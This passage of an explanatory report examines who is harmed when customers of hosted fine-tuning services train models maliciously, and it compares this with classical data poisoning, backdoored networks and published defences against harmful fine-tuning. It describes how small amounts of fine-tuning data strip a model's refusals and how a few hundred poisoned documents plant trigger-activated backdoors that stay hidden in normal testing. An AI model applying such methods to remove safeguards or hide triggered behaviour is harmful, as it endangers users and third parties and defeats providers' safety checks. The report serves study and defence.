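# Who and what is harmed when a customer of a fine-tuning service acts maliciously

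## How a hosted fine-tuning service works and who can be hurt through it

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples, which changes how the model behaves. A law firm may want a model that drafts letters in its house style, and a games company may want a character that never drops its role. Few such firms own the computers needed for training, and the makers of the strongest models do not share the weights, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. AI companies therefore sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider trains a model on them and runs it on its own servers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened a self-serve version for its GPT-3.5 model in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models.

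Most customers fine-tune models for ordinary, lawful purposes. A malicious customer wants a model that will do what the provider trained it to refuse, or one that will mistreat the people who talk to it. It is harder to identify who is harmed than in an ordinary break-in, because the attacker is a paying customer, the provider carries out the training itself, and the victim may never have heard of either.

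### One job from upload to use

The customer starts with a file of training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the most common form of the service, each line of the file holds one example conversation, with a user's request and the answer the customer wants the model to give. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning through its Azure cloud, has the same minimum but advises using hundreds or thousands of examples in *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. The customer alone chooses what goes into the file. It also picks the base model (the provider's model before the customer's training) and can choose technical settings such as the number of passes over the data.

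Next the provider inspects the file. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft screens the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If anything scores above a set severity, the job fails, the customer receives a message naming the categories, and Microsoft charges nothing. OpenAI appears to screen files too. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer reported an "unsafe training file" error for data they described as clean and fully within policy, and another complained that a data set failed the check a month after they had prepared it. Outsiders cannot tell whether those files were harmless, but the customers' irritation is real either way and counts among the harms that malicious customers cause others.

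The provider runs the training on its own machines, which takes minutes or hours and produces a separate model. The base model stays as it was, and other customers go on using it. A hostile customer who changes the model's behaviour therefore changes only a private copy.

Then the provider tests the copy. OpenAI assesses it in 13 categories, listed in the safety part of *Supervised fine-tuning*. They include instructions for illicit acts, several kinds of hateful and sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, propaganda, and the release of sensitive data. If too many test answers fail to meet a category's pass threshold, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model, checks them under the same four headings that it used for the training file, and records only whether the model can be deployed.

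Both companies' categories sort text by its content, but who is harmed depends just as much on who reads it. A lurid story does no obvious harm on a site for adult fiction but a good deal of harm in a homework app for ten-year-olds. The provider runs its test before the model has any readers.

A fine-tuned model that passes the provider's checks gets an identifier. At OpenAI, this consists of "ft:" followed by the base model's name, the customer's organisation and random characters. The customer's software sends requests with that identifier to the provider, which runs the model on its own servers and returns the answers. The customer never receives the model itself. The customer may also be several people. On Microsoft's service, for example, a company can let one employee train models and reserve deployment for another.

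Once a fine-tuned model is in use, the provider holds the weights and can switch the model off, and every request passes through its machines. The customer decides what the model is for, builds the product around it and chooses whom the outputs reach. The provider sees requests from one organisation and knows little about the people behind them. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each of their users, so that OpenAI can block one abuser without blocking the rest. This helps an honest customer with a few bad users, but does little about a malicious customer, who assigns the codes. OpenAI can also cut off the whole organisation after repeated violations, but then everyone who relied on the organisation's product loses it too.

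Tinker, a service sold by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, is an exception to this pattern. InfoQ covered its launch in *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). Tinker fine-tunes open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters so that anyone can retrain them, and the company schedules the work and supplies the processors. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allows the company to let customers download the weights of certain open models together with their changes. After a download, the company can still close the account, but it can no longer switch off the model or see what the model is doing.

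### Which services are open in October 2026

OpenAI is closing the best-known fine-tuning service in three stages, according to *Deprecations*, its timetable for retiring products. Organisations that had never run fine-tuning have been unable to begin since 7 May 2026. On 2 July 2026 OpenAI also shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model they were built on. For some, including fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o4-mini, that is scheduled for 23 October 2026.

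OpenAI gives no reason in the timetable, but it gave one in an email to developers quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors. Customers can now get what they want more cheaply and quickly through prompts, so OpenAI sees fewer uses that need fine-tuning.

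Neither the timetable nor the quoted email mentions abuse, and developers in the forum discussions did not suspect it either. One participant in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power, and the customer who opened *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* wondered whether the company wanted to save money. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models at short notice for safety or compliance reasons, but here it allowed eight months and left existing fine-tuned models running, which counts a little against a safety motive. This is weak evidence, since a company can have a motive it does not announce, but the wind-down does not prove that malicious customers drove OpenAI out of the fine-tuning business.

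Customers can also still fine-tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft. In May 2026, Microsoft offered fine-tuning for GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, with GPT-5 in private preview and a few open models, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen-32B, in public preview. It was also expanding the service. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced cheaper training for o4-mini from more than a dozen regions.

AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova and Titan models, a range of Meta's Llama models, and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, whose identifier dates it to March 2024. Google lets customers tune its Gemini models, and the sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, Google also tunes open models, including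 the Gemma 4 family.

Companies still sell fine-tuning, but many of the models they offer for it are some way behind their best. A malicious Bedrock customer who wants to fine-tune Claude, for example, gets a small model more than two years old. This limits the extra harm the service makes possible, though how much depends on what the customer could have done without it.

### The people who stand to lose

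Six parties come into it, and one person can belong to more than one of them.

- The provider, which owns the base model and runs the service. Sometimes two companies share this role, as when Amazon hosts a model that Anthropic made, and then a scandal can stain both.
- The customer, who orders the training and controls how the result is used.
- Downstream users, who use the customer's product and so talk to the fine-tuned model, often without knowing that anyone has retrained it.
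- Third parties, who use neither the service nor the product but whom the outputs reach: the recipient of a fraudulent email, say, or the subject of an invented accusation.
- Authors and other people whose writing or personal details went into the base model's training data. They have a stake if retraining makes the model give out material that the provider had taught it to withhold.
- The provider's other customers, who share the base model and live with whatever rules and checks the hostile customer provokes.

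### What was damaged, who suffered, who paid

Arguments about these parties often go wrong because people confuse three questions: which asset an attack damages, who the victim is, and who bears the loss. An asset is anything of value, such as a reputation, a secret or a safeguard.

Suppose a customer fine-tunes a hosted model to write messages in a bank's name, and a retired teacher loses £4,000 to one of them. The scheme damages her savings, the bank's reputation, and, only in the customer's copy of the model, the safety training that made the base model refuse such requests. The teacher is clearly a victim, the bank is probably one too, and the provider arguably is. How the bank and the provider respond also affects who bears the harm. If the bank refunds her, it takes on her financial loss, but she has still been deceived. If the provider responds with stricter screening, honest customers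 will have more files rejected.

Suppose the same customer trains the same model but never sends it a request. The customer has removed the safeguard from one private copy and broken the provider's usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models, but nobody has lost any money. This can be both an attack, because it damaged an asset, and harmless, because it had no victims.

There is evidence that the safeguard is separate from the model's underlying abilities and that fine-tuning can remove it. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, described experiments in which researchers imitated an adversary by fine-tuning two earlier models on a very small number of openly harmful examples. The models then complied with a broad range of harmful requests, including kinds the examples had not covered. The researchers thought the training had removed the guardrails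 and exposed behaviour that was already there, rather than adding new bad behaviour. If they are right, the customer in the bank example damaged only the provider's safety training, and the model could already write a convincing fraud when the provider put it on sale. The experiments do not settle whether to see the provider as the injured party, because the customer undid its work, or to hold it partly to blame, because it sold a model with that ability.

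Security specialists already have a list of possible victims. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE's *External Harms* covers adversaries who abuse their access to "a victim system" in order to cause harm outside it, whether to the organisation, to its users or to the general public. MITRE divides the entry further:

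- Financial harm is the loss of money or property through theft, fraud or pressure, in the wording that PromptRiskDB's *Financial Harm* reproduces.
- Reputational harm, in MITRE's *Reputational Harm*, is a decline in public trust in organisations.
- Societal harm reaches the general public or vulnerable groups, and the example in MITRE's *Societal Harm* is the exposure of children to vulgar content.
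- User harm, in MITRE's *User Harm*, falls on individual victims and not on the organisation, and it can itself be financial or reputational.
- Theft of intellectual property, in MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft*, means stealing models or costly training data from the organisation that owns them.

This is a useful checklist, and it recognises that the damage may fall outside the system under attack. But its categories mix a type of loss ("financial") with types of victim ("user" and "societal"), so the teacher's £4,000 counts as both financial and user harm. MITRE also has no category for whoever bears the loss in the end. Authors whose books are in the training data do not appear, because MITRE uses "intellectual property theft" to mean theft from the AI company.

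The term "victim system" is harder to apply. It fits an attack in which an intruder breaks into someone else's network. A fine-tuning customer has permission to use the provider's system, which does exactly what the provider built it to do, so calling it the victim system assumes that it is a victim, which is still an open question. "Its users" is also ambiguous. The provider's user is the customer, who in this case is the attacker, while the people we would naturally want to protect are the customer's own users, who may have no dealings with the provider.

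### The malicious customer and the careless one

Customers can produce a harmful fine-tuned model without meaning to. When Microsoft introduced its checks for GPT-4 fine-tuning, it wrote that it wanted to stop "bad actors from intentionally trying to adapt powerful models for malicious outcomes", but its screening also catches people who had no such intention. For example, a retailer might upload ten years of customer-service transcripts without reading them, abuse included, and get a chatbot that swears at shoppers. Another retailer might build the same chatbot on purpose, to drive off people who ask for refunds, and its shoppers would hear the same insults.

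A careless retailer is itself a victim, because it has lost money and goodwill on a model it did not want, while a malicious one has got what it paid for. A check that rejects the careless retailer's model helps the retailer, which will clean up its data and try again, but the same check is an obstacle to the malicious retailer. A good record of catching careless customers is therefore weak evidence of how often a service catches malicious ones, and a single rejection figure does not show which kind of customer the provider rejected.

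The provider also has trouble judging a customer's intent. A file full of abusive messages may come from someone who wants an abusive model, someone building a filter to detect abuse, or someone who never opened the file. A third retailer could have bad examples in its archive because an outsider put them there. That retailer is careless at most, and the attacker may never have had an account with the provider.

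## How data poisoning, where the model's owner is the victim, differs

Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves as the attacker wishes, as when an outsider slips bad examples into a retailer's archive. Security researchers had been studying it for well over a decade before companies began to sell fine-tuning of language models, and much of the vocabulary now used for hostile customers comes from that older work. In the older cases the victim is fairly easy to identify, because one party owns the model, trains it and relies on it, and an outsider corrupts it.

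### Worm detectors and spam filters

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The target was Polygraph, a system for stopping worms (programs that copy themselves between computers). Polygraph collected suspicious network traffic, found the strings of data that copies of a worm shared, and combined them into a signature that a firewall could block. Its designers knew that some harmless traffic would be collected by mistake, and they reported that Polygraph could work even when such traffic made up 80% of the collection.

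In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues describe an attack in which the worm creates the noise by sending a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy resembles that copy but lacks the few parts that every copy needs in order to work, so Polygraph builds signatures from the wrong material. In this attack, 50% noise was enough to stop Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures. Its designers had measured a higher tolerance, but for accidental noise.

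In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did something similar to SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from mail that people have already sorted, and gives each word a score:

score = share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing the word + share of legitimate mail containing the word)

Suppose an office trains the filter on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and "invoice" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01), or about 0.09, so it counts as a sign of legitimate mail. An attacker then sends 101 junk messages that all contain "invoice", and the staff correctly mark them as spam. The word now appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.68. SpamBayes smooths these scores and combines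 the most informative ones to classify each message, so if enough words have inflated scores, the filter will send a real invoice to the spam folder.

Nelson and colleagues did this with an entire English dictionary at once, putting all 98,568 of its words in each attack message. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that it would have been useless to most users. The 1% figure makes the attack look a little more efficient than it was, because the messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained about seven times as many words as all the original mail combined, and an administrator who looked at message sizes might well have noticed.

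A narrower attack targets a single message. A contractor who can guess the wording of a competitor's bid sends the buyer junk mail containing those words, so that the buyer's filter discards the bid when it arrives. In a test with 300 attack messages and only 30% of the words guessed correctly, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targeted messages.

The owner is plainly a victim here, but not the only one. In the set-up that Nelson and colleagues describe, an organisation trains one filter on everybody's mail, so staff who never received an attack message can lose mail as well. The attacker's competitor loses a contract because of a filter it neither owns nor uses. The case is simple because everyone except the attacker wanted the filter to work.

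### Two hundred and fifty documents

Developers of large language models take most of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish, so a poisoner needs no access to the company. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), that would be roughly 155,000 documents of ordinary length, and larger models would require more.

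Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which is close to the most efficient amount, and also trained the two smallest sizes separately on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times. The documents taught the models a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, a certain phrase made the models produce gibberish.

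The researchers tested whether the backdoor worked by measuring perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text did not protect the larger model.

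This is strong evidence about how many documents an attacker needs, but weaker evidence about whether such an attack would work on a commercial product, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and the researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that companies apply afterwards. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The researchers state that they have not demonstrated a successful attack from start to finish.

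If somebody managed to poison the base model's training data, the damage would affect the company and everyone who builds on the model, including customers of its fine-tuning service. A hostile customer damages only a private copy, so classical poisoning is more serious when measured by how many people the damaged model affects.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's hosted service. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Again, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data, and for Llama this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

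When the researchers used OpenAI's service, they wrote the file, ordered the training and received the model they had designed, just as a hostile customer would. But they meant the experiment to show what happens to a company when an outsider has tampered with its data. One experiment can represent both cases because the file and the finished model would be the same, and the only difference is who wanted the result.

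### The trainer who betrays the client

So far the attacker has touched only the data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered an attacker who does the training. A client wants an image-recognition network, lacks the computers to train it and hires someone who has them. The client specifies the network's structure and the trainer sends back the finished parameters. Since the client does not fully trust the trainer, it holds back a private set of test images and accepts the model only if

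A(F, D) ≥ a*

where F is the model that came back, D is the private test set, A is the model's accuracy on that set and a* is the lowest accuracy the client will accept. A dishonest trainer must meet this condition and also make the model give different answers from an honestly trained one whenever the input contains a trigger. The two aims hardly conflict, because the client does not know the trigger and so has no reason to put it in the test images.

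Gu and colleagues built such a network for American street signs. It read stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small mark, such as a yellow Post-it note, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. The damage partly survived when they retrained the network on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting buyer might, and the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

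A carmaker that bought this network would own the model and be the victim of a fraud. The people in the car and at the junction would be harmed more than the carmaker, and they would never have heard of the trainer. So even in 2017, it was too simple to say that poisoning harms only the owner.

The betrayal can still happen in today's fine-tuning services. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a rogue employee of a provider who adds a backdoor to a client's training data and removes the evidence after training. The client cannot detect what happened as long as the trigger stays secret. Gu and colleagues concluded that clients should choose a trustworthy provider. A provider has the same difficulty with its customers. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), which proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning, assumes that the provider does not know beforehand whether a customer's file contains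 harmful examples. Like the client in 2017, the provider has to rely on inspecting and testing something that another party shaped.

### Who supplies, who trains, who is fooled

The table sets the hostile customer beside the other four cases.

| Setting | Who supplies the data | Who trains | Who is deceived, and about what | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned spam filter | Anyone who sends the organisation mail, including the attacker | The organisation | The organisation, about what the attack messages will teach its filter | The organisation, staff who miss mail, and senders whose messages vanish |
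| Poisoned web data | Countless people who publish online, with the attacker among them | The company that owns the model | The company, about what some of its documents are for | The company, and potentially everyone who uses the model or builds on it |
| Dishonest hired trainer | The client, with secret additions by the trainer | The trainer | The client, about what the model does when it meets the trigger | The client, and people who depend on its product or cross its path |
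| Hostile fine-tuning customer | The customer | The provider, on the customer's order | The provider, about what the customer wants the model for; sometimes downstream users, about what they are talking to | Nobody if the model goes unused; otherwise possibly downstream users, third parties and the provider |
| Honest customer with contaminated data | The customer, who got some of it from an outsider | The provider | The customer and the provider, about what is in the file | The customer, often its downstream users, and possibly the provider and third parties |

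One can identify the deceived party by asking who would stop or change the training if everyone knew all the facts beforehand. The organisation would delete the 101 messages, the AI company would drop the 250 documents, the client would hire a different trainer, and an honest retailer would clean up its file. The hostile customer would change nothing, because it is getting the model it ordered. Any objection would have to come from the provider, which would refuse the job, or from downstream users, who would avoid the product if they knew how the customer had trained it.

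This seems to me the main difference between hostile fine-tuning and classical poisoning, and it means that "misbehaves" in the definition of poisoning depends on whose standard is used. When one organisation owns, trains and depends on a spam filter, only its standard matters. In a hosted fine-tuning service, the provider owns and trains the model while the customer depends on it. A model that writes convincing messages in a bank's name therefore misbehaves by the provider's standard but works very well for the customer.

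This difference also affects defences. Nelson and colleagues proposed one that measures how each new message changes the filter's accuracy and leaves out any message that lowers it substantially. It worked well against the dictionary attack. It would not work on a customer's file if the provider measured accuracy on the customer's own task, because a hostile customer's examples improve the model's performance on that task. The provider therefore needs a separate measure. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the defender two goals, to keep the model useful for the customer's task and to keep it within the safety rules.

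The provider is not always deceived. A customer might openly order an abusive chatbot from a service whose rules allow it, and the people who talk to that chatbot could still suffer. Even a deceived provider may not be a victim. *Surgery* (2026), for instance, places the whole responsibility for safety on the provider and mentions legal liability if it fails.

### The honest customer with contaminated data

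Companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack less than that of poisoning the web, so we can't assume it is common.

Suppose a retailer pays an agency to write sample conversations for a customer-service chatbot. Someone at the agency plants examples that teach the model to approve any refund when the shopper uses an odd phrase. The file passes the provider's screening, and the retailer tries out the chatbot and likes it. The person who planted the examples then uses the phrase to collect refunds.

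This is classical data poisoning carried out through a fine-tuning service, with the customer as the victim. The retailer has lost money and has a model it would never have ordered. The provider did what its customer asked, and nothing in the file broke the provider's content rules. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem. The models that Souly and colleagues backdoored through fine-tuning behaved normally without the trigger, and the backdoored Llama model scored about as well on standard ability tests as one fine-tuned on clean data.

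If the planted examples had taught the chatbot to help with fraud, the provider would have struggled to tell the retailer from a hostile customer, who could also blame a contractor when caught. The provider would have to look beyond the training file and check where the examples came from and, once it knew the trigger, who was sending it. It could also watch how the customer responded to a warning, since an honest retailer would want the model taken down.

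Harmless business data can accidentally shift a model away from its refusals, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, so weakened refusals do not prove that there was an attacker. Providers put a model through expensive safety training before they offer it for fine-tuning and do not repeat it for each customer, so they in effect assume that the refusals will survive whatever the customer uploads.

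### One power under two headings

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative AI partly by the attacker's goal. Three goals also apply to older kinds of AI: disrupting a system, making it produce wrong results, and accessing private information. They add a goal for generative AI, "misuse enablement", which they define as a "circumvention of technical restrictions imposed by the AI system's owner on its use". Their example is a restriction meant to prevent outputs that could harm others.

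That definition involves both the owner whose restrictions the attacker gets around and the other people whom the outputs could hurt, but Vassilev and colleagues do not say which of them is the victim. Under their wording, a malicious customer succeeds as soon as they get around the restriction, even if they never use the finished model. The term is therefore little help in identifying who was harmed.

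They also classify attacks by the power that the attacker needs. One such power is "model control", the ability to change a model's parameters, and they name public fine-tuning services and openly available weights as ways to get it. An attacker with model control can carry out either of two attacks:

- Model poisoning means interfering with a model during training by way of its parameters. The typical case in their discussion of generative AI is an attacker who offers other developers a ready-made model with a backdoor in it.
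- Fine-tuning circumvention means fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals or other safety measures built into it.

A data poisoner and an attacker who circumvents safeguards have the same power and may do the same technical work. Vassilev and colleagues do not explain how to distinguish the two attacks, but their examples suggest that the difference depends on who ends up with the model. The poisoner passes it on to somebody who believes it is sound, while the attacker who circumvents safeguards can keep it and use it.

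A hostile customer can do both by removing the safeguards through the provider's service and then putting the model in a public product, where a backdoor would work against the customer's own users. The two headings are therefore more useful for classifying acts than for classifying attackers.

Fine-tuning circumvention also gets much less attention than poisoning. It has a glossary entry and a place in the list of attacker powers, but no section of its own. The only misuse attack in the index is prompt injection (slipping instructions into a model's input), so the index has plenty on strangers who tamper with models but nothing on paying customers who retrain them.

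### Are "poisoning" and "victim model" the right words?

Hostile fine-tuning can reasonably be called a form of poisoning. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups poisoning with harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards), because in all three, data compromises a model. This grouping makes sense for an engineer, since bad examples change a model in much the same way whoever wrote them, and a method for spotting them may help against both outsiders and customers. The NIST glossary defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, as a hostile customer does.

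Calling malicious fine-tuning "poisoning" causes confusion when people use the word to work out who was wronged. Wang and Luan describe both poisoning and harmful fine-tuning as injecting malicious samples into a training pipeline to cause misbehaviour. "Injecting" suggests that the owner of the data did not want the samples there, but a hostile customer owns the file and chose every line of it. The customer has therefore not tampered with anyone else's data. They may still use the resulting model to harm someone, and the wrong would then lie in that use.

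So "poisoning" is the right word for what the agency did to the retailer, but it is misleading for what a hostile customer does to its own copy of the model. If a provider used customers' files to train its next base model, however, a hostile customer would be a poisoner in the full sense, because its examples would reach people who had not asked for them.

Like MITRE's "victim system", the common term "victim model" treats the system under attack as the victim, even when someone else is harmed. This is harmless shorthand for a spam filter, because the organisation that owns the filter suffers when it fails. After a hostile fine-tuning job, "victim model" could mean either the untouched base model or the customer's copy, and neither identifies the person who lost money. It is better to use "victim" as Nelson and colleagues did, for the person whose mail went missing.

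## The view that the provider is the victim

Most researchers who design defences for hosted fine-tuning treat the provider as the party under attack. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of this view in their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, which they have since extended into 2026. They argue that because the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider delivers any harmful answer. It therefore "cannot deny its liability" and may face serious legal consequences.

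Huang and colleagues describe two kinds of customer who could cause this, neither of whom is simply looking for help with fraud. One uploads harmful examples by accident because nobody filtered the data, which they think happens more often. The other sets out to frame the provider by training a model to misbehave, sending it harmful requests and using the answers as evidence against the company.

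That omission makes more sense in light of an appendix where Huang and colleagues ask why anyone would attack their own model and why the provider should care. They answer that if customers train and run a model themselves, the provider is not clearly responsible for what it produces. On their account, the provider has reason to care about a customer's model because it hosts the model, and an attack on the provider requires an attacker who would gain from its troubles.

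This is a reasonable account of who may have to answer for harmful outputs, but it does not identify who is hurt. The retired teacher who lost £4,000 to a message in her bank's name would have lost the same amount if the customer had downloaded the same model and run it on a rented computer, though the provider would have been in less trouble.

Huang and colleagues also argue that a company can be partly to blame even if it doesn't host the model. In their view, the publisher of an open-weight model is partly liable for the model's harmful behaviour because it didn't filter harmful material out of the training data. The same could be true of a provider that hosts its model, which would make the provider a contributor to the harm as well as a possible victim.

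Later papers mostly repeat the premise about hosting in a sentence or two. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the onus of safety "squarely on the service provider", and *Surgery* and *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, both from 2026, express the same idea. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different concern, that somebody could exploit the compromised model for malicious purposes. Yet it builds the same sort of defence and evaluates it by the same two measures, so whom researchers regard as the victim seems to make little difference to the engineering.

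The view can hold even if the provider is partly to blame. A security firm that fails to stop a burglary has let its client down and may also lose the contract, which is a real loss. But the firm's loss results from the client's. Whether the provider's losses also result from someone else's depends on the asset.

### The refusals that safety training bought

Huang and colleagues define harmful fine-tuning by the loss of the refusals that the provider trained into the model. Comparing it with data poisoning, they note that a backdoor can serve many purposes, but harmful fine-tuning aims only to break down the model's safety training.

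Researchers track the loss with two numbers. One is the harmful score, the share of a model's answers to harmful test requests that a classifier or judge marks as harmful:

harmful score = answers marked harmful ÷ harmful requests sent

The other measure is fine-tune accuracy, which is how well the model does the customer's own task. If the customer wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative, accuracy is the share of new reviews that the model sorts correctly. A good defence keeps the harmful score low and accuracy about the same as it would be without the defence.

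Huang and colleagues illustrate both numbers with Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose the version without safety training so that they could do that training themselves and see what happened to it. They trained the model on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, in 50 passes. Then, acting as the provider, they fine-tuned it on a customer's file of 1,000 examples, in 20 passes. Part of the file came from SST2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, and the rest was harmful questions with harmful answers. They varied the harmful share from run to run and, for comparison, fine-tuned a copy without safety training in the same way. A classifier then graded the models' answers.

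The harmful score rose substantially as the harmful share of the file grew, while film reviews alone barely affected it. The safety-trained model was slightly more resistant than the comparison copy, but a large enough harmful share overcame this resistance. Accuracy on the film reviews hardly changed. Huang and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model became worse at predicting the safe answers from its safety training as the harmful share grew, which suggests that the new training was overwriting the old. When they fine-tuned on harmful examples alone, the model also got better at predicting harmful answers that were not in the file.

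Yi and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, with a file of 1,000 examples and 1,000 harmful test requests. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own defence, SafeGrad. At each training step, SafeGrad computes one change that would help the customer's task and another that would preserve the refusals. Where the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the change for the customer's task.

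| Harmful share of the customer's file | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.38% | 94.15% | 94.50% | 94.38% | 94.04% |
| Harmful score, SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Accuracy, SafeGrad | 93.69% | 93.58% | 93.92% | 93.46% | 93.92% |

Yi and colleagues tested accuracy on 872 review sentences, so the difference between 94.38% and 94.04% is three sentences. A careless customer who checked only whether the model could classify reviews would not know that it no longer refused most of the requests it used to refuse.

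These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning can destroy refusals. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in a commercial service, because the researchers trained small open models and did not put the training file through a provider's screening or the finished model through its final test. Accidental damage can also be large. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 1.5% of malicious requests before fine-tuning. It failed to refuse 45% after 20 passes over harmless examples of database queries, and 100% after 20 passes over openly harmful examples.

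It is also unclear how much the provider has lost. The base model still refuses, the customer has paid for the training, and the provider can delete the damaged copy. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* cites an earlier experiment in which removing a model's refusals through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20.

A defender of the view could reply that the provider has lost an assurance, which is worth more than any single copy. Without fine-tuning, it can test one model and vouch for what all its customers receive. With fine-tuning, it has to check every copy. It could repeat the safety training on each copy, but Huang and colleagues give two reasons providers usually don't. It would take too much computing power, and it might spoil the performance the customer paid for. This is a real and continuing burden, although careless customers impose it as well as hostile ones.

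### Whom the two measures leave out

The harmful score has some faults even as a measure of refusals. Huang and colleagues tested the kind of classifier that marked their Llama answers and found that it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. If it made the same errors on a model's answers, and h were the true share of harmful answers, the score would be:

measured score = 0.9229 × h + 0.0364 × (1 − h)

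A model that never gave a harmful answer would score about 4%, and one that always did would score about 92%. A one- or two-point difference between defences with very low scores may therefore be meaningless.

One of *SafeTuneBed*'s measures of harm counts any reply without a refusal keyword as a successful attack, even if the reply is gibberish. The paper also reports that over 60% of 24 recent defences were each tested on a combination of data sets that no other defence had used, which makes their scores hard to compare.

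A bigger problem for identifying victims is that the harmful score measures a model's answers but not who receives them. A model that scores 4% may have hurt many people if its customer runs a popular product, while one that scores 54% has hurt nobody if it never gets another request after the test.

The score also depends on whether the text looks harmful by itself. "Your account is locked, please ring this number" is an ordinary sentence when a bank sends it. When a fraudster sends it, the harm comes from a false name and a false number, and nothing in the sentence itself would lead a classifier to flag it. The same is true of bad advice that a chatbot politely gives the customer's users. The classifier would also miss a model repeating pages of somebody's novel, since the text of a novel is usually harmless.

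Fine-tune accuracy doesn't fill the gap, because it measures what the customer gets. Many defences combine the two concerns in one formula, which Yi and colleagues write as:

L_total = L_user + ρ × L_align

L_user is the model's error on the customer's file, L_align is its error on safe answers that the provider chose, and ρ sets how much the safe answers count. Training minimizes the total. The formula has one term for what the customer wants and one for what the provider wants, so it accounts for everyone else's interests only as far as the provider's examples happen to protect them.

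The measures also capture the provider's own losses poorly. They can show that a fine-tuned copy has stopped refusing harmful requests, but not whether the provider lost a client, paid a fine or spent more time on checks.

### The usage policy, and whether breaking it harms anyone

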